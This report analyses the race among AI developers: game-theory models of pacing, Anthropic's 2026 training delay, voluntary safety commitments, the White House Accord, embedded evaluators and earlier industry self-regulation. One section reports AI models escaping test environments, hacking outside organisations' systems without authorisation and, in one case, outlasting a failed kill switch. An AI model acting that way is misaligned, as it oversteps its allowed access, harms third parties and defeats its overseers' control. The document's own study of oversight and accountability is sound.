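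They were hopeful because companies that meet repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish betrayal, which makes a single-round game look too pessimistic. But they added that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round. Faster progress leaves companies fewer rounds in which to build trust, so that caveat matters more in 2026 than it did in 2019. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

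### Which game are they playing?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this exchange as its starting point. The two answers suggest an assurance game, since an executive who preferred racing alone would want to keep going while the others paused. But such an executive would also have good reason to give the same answer in public, in the hope that rivals would slow down.

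The size of the danger can settle which game it is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster, which grows or at least does not shrink as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Three outcomes are possible, depending on how high the risk is compared with the profits from pressing on:

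- At low risk, the firms race, and no equilibrium in which each responds only to the current state of play keeps them pacing permanently.
- At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves.
- At high risk, pacing can sustain itself and all-out racing cannot.

These correspond roughly to the dilemma, the assurance game and the game with a penalty, except that here the danger, not a legal penalty, deters racing. In the intermediate range, a firm cannot bring about joint pacing just by slowing down. In one worked example, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival never slows, and starts racing again. It ends up with 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. A firm that cares only about profit will not accept even this 1.5 percent loss. At high risk, however, a leader gains from pacing for a short time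 even if its rival never does, because the safer period is worth more than the lead it gives up.

The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so an executive who sincerely warns that a catastrophe is likely may have a selfish reason for some restraint as well as a moral one. Firms that also cared about harm to the public would slow down at lower levels of risk. But nobody knows the true hazard well enough to say which range the industry is in, and executives who disagree about the danger may think they face different incentives.

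Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals can see a model only when a firm deploys it, the firm can race in private and build a lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove this delay, which is a reason for a company to let them in even before its rivals do. But transparency can also encourage companies to wait for others to stop first. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, each firm would prefer to stop only once it knows that the other has. Somewhat faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting and can undo an agreement to stop early, while very fast detection restores the agreement. If firms trust each other too little, they keep racing until disaster strikes.

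*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people race for reasons beyond calculation. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but raised the participant's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In the experiment, early momentum, the opponent's conduct and fear of falling behind drove unsafe play, which appetite for risk alone could not explain. This set-up leaves out the harm that an AI catastrophe would also do to careful companies, and running a company is not much like playing a game in a study. Still, the finding suggests that if a leader slows down, the others may see a chance to catch up rather than slow down too.

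*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma reading. It argues that racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities) is not in a developer's own interest, because people overestimate what the winner would gain, hurried development adds to the risks, and each racer makes its opponents more likely to race. If that is right, some developers are racing because they have misjudged their payoffs, and good evidence about the dangers might slow them down without any law.

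### How much safety a lead can buy

A company that is well ahead can slow down with less risk of losing its lead than one with a close rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes this in an early model of an AI race. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

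A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If μ = 1 and enmity is full (*e* = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose complete safety and there is no risk. These percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts, but they show how much the risk can depend on the number of racers and on how badly each wants the others to lose.

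If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.3. If it chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and would do so because it has nothing to lose. The leader's extra caution would therefore raise the chance of disaster from 70 percent to more than 80 percent.

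This is the best theoretical case against unilateral restraint, but it makes some strong assumptions: that the first team to finish ends the race, that the loser hates losing as much as it hates disaster, and that a leader can lose everything by being cautious for a few weeks. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which a leader that falls behind can recover, and that arriving second sometimes has advantages. The result also depends on enmity, *e*. With *e* at 0.5, the same lead of 0.3 supports a safety level of 0.6. Amodei's case for staying at the frontier rests on keeping AI out of the hands of authoritarian states, so he is assuming a high *e* towards at least some rivals.

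Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when each team can see both teams' capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh, however, found that openness helps sustain pacing. The results differ because Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is but choose only once and cannot react to each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up. Openness is therefore safer when companies have an arrangement for slowing down that it can help protect.

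### The race to the top

All these models treat the companies' payoffs as fixed. Amodei thinks a responsible company can change them by appealing to recruits, customers and the media. He calls this the "Race to the Top". In the two-developer game, a company that paces alone would get more than 0, because good engineers would want to work there, and a company that races alone would get less than it hoped. Amodei also expects rivals to adopt published safety methods, and he expects detailed risk reports to improve public oversight.

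He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the lead that gives a company more influence over its rivals also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate.

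The recruitment signal is also less reliable than it looks. Mowshowitz worries that candidates cite a practice as a reason for choosing Anthropic because they want to fit in there, which misleads the companies they turned down about how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. Amodei's evidence that other companies then take an interest comes from his own conversations, and companies may take an interest without changing their policies.

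Published safety frameworks are the best evidence in his favour. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But METR, then called ARC Evals, had developed the idea and was urging several developers to adopt it, and the British government had asked companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic's example probably helped, though nobody can say how much.

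Rivals have been much less willing to copy restraint. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, followed by the rush of competition that Anthropic had hoped to avoid. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023.

The influence developers have on each other, which Amodei hopes will raise safety standards, can also lower them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

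In the autumn of 2026, outside evaluation again spread more easily than slowing down. Within hours of Amodei's September essay, Altman promised access for outside evaluators, and a White House accord later encouraged the practice across the industry. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini model one day before Anthropic announced its delay. OpenAI had paused its most ambitious training, but it did so in response to its own safety problems and with Florida's lawsuit pending, so the pause was hardly imitation.

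OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be good but weaker than other methods, partly because developers could game the measure. In any case, the proposal is for developers to slow down together. So far, rivals have copied practices that slowed them only a little, and have wanted other developers to join them before accepting longer delays.

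### What Anthropic did in November 2026

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the long initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would delay again if it was not satisfied with its progress. The company planned to use the extra time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

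Anthropic took several other steps, which Constantin describes:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had improved. Some launches slipped as a result.
- It adopted its 14-day waiting period for every new model that advances the frontier. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow longer.
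- It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed untroubled. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though other news may also have affected the price. A company whose share price doesn't fall when it slows down has less reason to fear doing it again.

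Outsiders could not tell how much of the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a sham after such a public statement. Embedded evaluators could find out by comparing the new schedule with the old one.

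### How much time the steps buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how these steps would affect the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week delay to pretraining would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep finding better methods during the delay, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever they learn before then.

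The 14-day wait does more, because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Lifland estimates that it would delay an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research, by a median of about two weeks. He estimates a delay of about four weeks for an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

Both figures assume that the developer keeps up the wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the effect is modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

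These numbers are rough. Lifland gives medians, and he stresses that those for the longer waiting period Amodei wants in law come from wide distributions. The original version of the model based its forecasts on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what length of task would amount to full automation of coding, or how fast the trend will steepen. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any single date, because errors about when AI will reach a milestone affect all the estimates similarly.

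A company could choose to do much more on its own. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay the rapid, self-reinforcing phase of AI progress by about a year. In their example of a developer's allocation before any cap, capabilities research takes up 64 percent. Their proposal is for the whole industry, and a company that adopted the cap alone would probably lose its lead well before that year had passed.

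That loss limits what a lone slowdown can achieve. Suppose the leader is six weeks ahead and delays a dangerous capability by ten weeks. Its nearest rival, if it keeps its pace, gets there first, so the world gains at most six weeks. But a leader that slows down may also slow its followers a little, because they learn from it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American companies would leave Chinese ones with weaker models to distil, meaning to train their own models on, and worse methods to steal. The same should hold to a lesser degree between one company and its rivals.

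The work done during a delay also matters. Anthropic meant to spend its six weeks on alignment and security, and if that work makes the next model safer, it has value even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives an example of how the company might weigh this against its lead. If Anthropic sees an 80 percent chance that things go well if it develops powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does, then stopping altogether and leaving the work to others would lower the chance of a good outcome.

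On those figures, a short delay can still be worthwhile. If it adds ten percentage points to the chance that a rival takes the lead, it needs to raise Anthropic's own chance of a good outcome from 80 percent to a little over 82. Someone who thinks Anthropic is no safer than its rivals would accept a longer delay, because they would see no harm in losing the lead.

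## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments?

Outside evaluation and published safety frameworks have spread mainly through voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces as such. Four sets of them matter most for frontier AI:

| Commitment | Who made it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Nobody | Nothing specified |
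| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| Safety frameworks, since 2023 | Each company for itself | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | Since 2026, possible fines in California for large developers |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026 | Six companies | Company staff, an outside evaluator and a board committee | Nothing specified |

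A company that breaks a voluntary commitment can still face legal action. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive the public, and shareholders can sue over false statements. Either would have to show exactly what the company promised and that it did something else, which is hard when the promise is vague.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. They promised to have people inside and outside the company try to make new models misbehave, share what they learned about risks with governments and one another, and guard the weights of unreleased models. They also promised to reward outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. Finally,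 they agreed to research risks to society and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, but Musk's xAI did not sign.

The July text applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time. The September text applied to any model more powerful than the signer's own best, so it also covered companies well behind the frontier. All the commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

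In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, then looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

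The companies scored an average of 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the US government, and no company showed that it had supported efforts to help citizens understand AI.

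A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept a promise. The company may have kept it without saying so publicly. The signers had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some of the high scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that produced neither got the points automatically. Meta earned a child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

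The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The leading developers may have been doing most of these things before they promised to. The White House didn't ask companies in 2023 to report on what they had done. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies do so, for example six months after making a commitment, and that they also say whether they would have done the same things anyway.

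In July 2023 OpenAI also made a more precise pledge, which is easier to check. It promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team, which OpenAI had dissolved earlier that month, never received that share.

### Thresholds the companies set for themselves

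The promises made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further on paper. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, as well as China's Zhipu AI, France's Mistral and South Korea's Samsung. The British and South Korean governments brokered the deal, but neither gained any power to check compliance, and each company chose its own thresholds.

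The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 eventual signers had done so by March. xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months. It released that version in August, about three months late.

Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on risk management, graded those 12 frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent. Hardly any of the companies had specified the capability level at which they would pause development. They had therefore published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, but left out most of the provisions that would have limited what they could do.

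The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has an expert panel grade AI companies. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI did best with a C+, and none of the eight companies got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades rest on the panel's judgement, and the institute wants tighter limits on AI, but SaferAI's more mechanical method led to much the same conclusion, that companies publish a good deal about safety and commit to little that would stop them.

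Vague wording has made it hard to settle accusations that developers broke their commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the full safety report weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping its public promises. The signers had agreed to be transparent about how they carried out the commitments but had set no deadline for reporting on a particular model.

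A similar dispute arose soon after California began to require large developers to follow their own frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rated the model a high risk for cyberattacks, and the group said the company's framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model with that rating. OpenAI answered that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and called its framework's wording ambiguous.

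### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary commitment that has changed considerably. The original version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it was scaling faster than it could put the required safeguards in place.

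That promise applied almost regardless of what rivals did. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its limits only in consultation with governments.

A footnote in the October 2024 version made a much wider exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it used this exception, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

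In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to a model for the first time. Days earlier, it had revised its safety policy so that this level no longer had to protect the model's weights against theft by sophisticated insiders.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders judged both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, it promised more openness through a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders would review.

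Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody if the company stopped training while its competitors raced on. Anthropic's other reasons were that tests often could not establish whether a model was dangerous or safe, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not meet some of the higher requirements alone, such as protecting weights from the most capable state-backed hackers.

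Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, approved of the new reports but took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Mowshowitz thought the change damaged trust in Anthropic's future promises.

Kaplan's argument has some force, since a rival can undo much of the benefit of one developer stopping alone. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do is only useful if the company keeps it when they refuse to pause. The new condition is also weak, because Anthropic's narrow lead would justify only short delays, and the executives whom a delay would hurt decide whether the condition applies.

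Anthropic did delay its next model nine months later, though no rule required it to. So it was still willing to hold back after dropping the promise, but rivals and governments can no longer predict when it will. That makes it harder for them to plan a response, and harder still to match the delay.

### Models that got out during testing

The incidents of 2026 tested the companies' internal controls more severely than any grading had. Besides the attack that hit Hugging Face, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. It also says Meta and OpenAI disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one escaped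 containment and its kill switch failed, according to a report linked in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

The 2023 commitments treated testing as protection for the public, but in these cases the tests themselves put outsiders at risk before the companies had released anything. A company could have kept its promise to test a model for hacking skills and still have harmed a stranger's computer system. Better promises about release would not have helped, because the risk came from poorly isolated test environments.

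Three competing developers had the same kind of failure within a few months, so carelessness at one company is a poor explanation. Test environments built for earlier models may have been too weak for newer ones. But OpenAI staff had apparently anticipated problems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a *New York Times* report from the day of the Accord that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

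The companies deserve some credit for disclosing the incidents. California's law defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a developer may have no duty to report a break-in that hurts nobody. But the owner of a hacked system may notice the attack and go public first, so the decision to disclose is less generous than it looks. Outsiders cannot know how many escapes the companies noticed and kept to themselves. A company's report on an incident can also leave out what its managers knew. The public learned about the ignored warnings at OpenAI from leaked emails.

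Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, under a California statute against unauthorised access to computers. They argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. The case may reveal more about what happened. If the plaintiffs win, developers will have a financial reason to isolate their tests properly, which none of the voluntary commitments gave them.

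### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed a short document called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 voluntary commitments, did not sign this document.

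The text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways";
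- an internal team with the power to ensure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the staff and the auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They accepted that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and said they would carry out the steps in any case.

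The design closely follows how large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. Corporate auditing works as well as it does because outside auditors apply common accounting standards and the authorities can punish false accounts. The Accord has no equivalent of either. It calls for "robust" controls without defining them, and none of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may scale.

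Judged by the recommendations of Wang and colleagues, the Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by specifying who inside and outside a company should check its controls. The 2023 signers named nobody. The Accord still does not define what would count as success, and it applies the same terms to a chipmaker as to the developers of frontier models. It also gives the public no way to verify compliance. According to TechSpot, companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

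Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which would be the natural agency to pursue a company for breaking a public promise.

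The signers interpreted the Accord differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg described it the same way. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which he had been demanding all month. Basu thought Sacks was treating the Accord as if the work were finished. If legislators agree with Sacks, the Accord could make a binding law less likely, although its text leaves room for one.

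The companies have less choice about another voluntary arrangement. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the scheme has since become a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It says the White House decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when a company may release the model, all without authority from Congress and under a framework that the White House refuses to publish.

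If that account is right, companies' compliance shows how much power the White House has over them and is little evidence that they keep promises they could safely break. Outsiders also can't judge whether the rules in a secret framework are any good.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators has produced the most checkable results so far. Six days after Amodei's September essay, the company announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators can follow decisions about how to build and deploy a model and talk directly to employees. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

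On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information from their reports but cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

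Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a nonprofit, fits that description better than Accenture does. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits from good relations with AI developers and from its clients' confidence in the developers' models. Its tests can still be useful, but this conflict of interest is a reason to want the results published.

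OpenAI took two months to turn Altman's September promise into agreements. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Assessors who may examine only some subjects can miss a problem elsewhere, however honestly they report. METR works at both companies, which might help it compare them but also suggests that few organisations can do this work.

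Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them. Evaluators also need more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses that they need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes.

METR published its first findings under the new arrangement on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals with the danger that AI could speed up its own development beyond anyone's control. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

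The review also let outsiders compare what Anthropic told the public with what it believed. In the public version of its August report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but said the speedup was less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

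The public sentence accurately reported the company's best guess, but it left readers with the impression that Anthropic was safely below a line it might already have crossed. Only someone with access to the private report and the freedom to publish could have discovered this and told others. On this occasion, the evaluators did what Amodei had said they would.

However, the evaluators could not show the public most of their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, they disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its conclusions depended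 on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason for the cuts is respectable for a company that wants to slow the industry down, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up its research could help rivals speed up theirs. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. They also have to trust METR's reading of the hidden evidence, though METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

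## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Self-regulation, in which an industry writes, monitors and enforces its own rules, has a long history in dangerous trades. Researchers have closely studied two American programmes: Responsible Care, which chemical companies started, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which nuclear operators started. Each followed a disaster that had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Responsible Care expelled no members in its first decade, whereas pressure from INPO helped remove the leaders of a large utility.

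### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14 percent of the American public had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent in 1980. Industry polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. The industry's main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to take part. The industry also hoped to avoid government intervention, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004).

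Members accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes didn't specify what results companies had to achieve. One called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association relied on embarrassment and offers of help to get companies to comply, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

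King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation program, Responsible Care, worked without formal sanctions. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms through 1996, using the yearly reports of toxic emissions that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had collected from individual plants since 1987. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. Only 130 of the firms took part in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large firms that owned about a third of the plants.

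The firms that joined were bigger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They were also dirtier than other firms in the same branches. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. They therefore hesitated to say that the programme had done harm, but they found no evidence that it had helped.

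The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the fall in members' pollution can't by itself be credited to Responsible Care. After 1990, members improved no faster than they had before, while non-members began to improve faster. King and Lenox suspect that some companies used membership to hide their lack of effort, since outsiders could no longer easily tell which companies were trying and which had only signed up.

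Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later improved on King and Lenox's method. In an early draft of their study, they objected that few firms had joined or left during the period, which gave King and Lenox little to compare. They also objected that some of the data on plants' output was close to useless, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of the programme from the kind of firm that joined it, they used facts about a company's other plants, which might affect its decision to join but should not affect pollution at the plant being studied.

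They found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside it. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of reductions.

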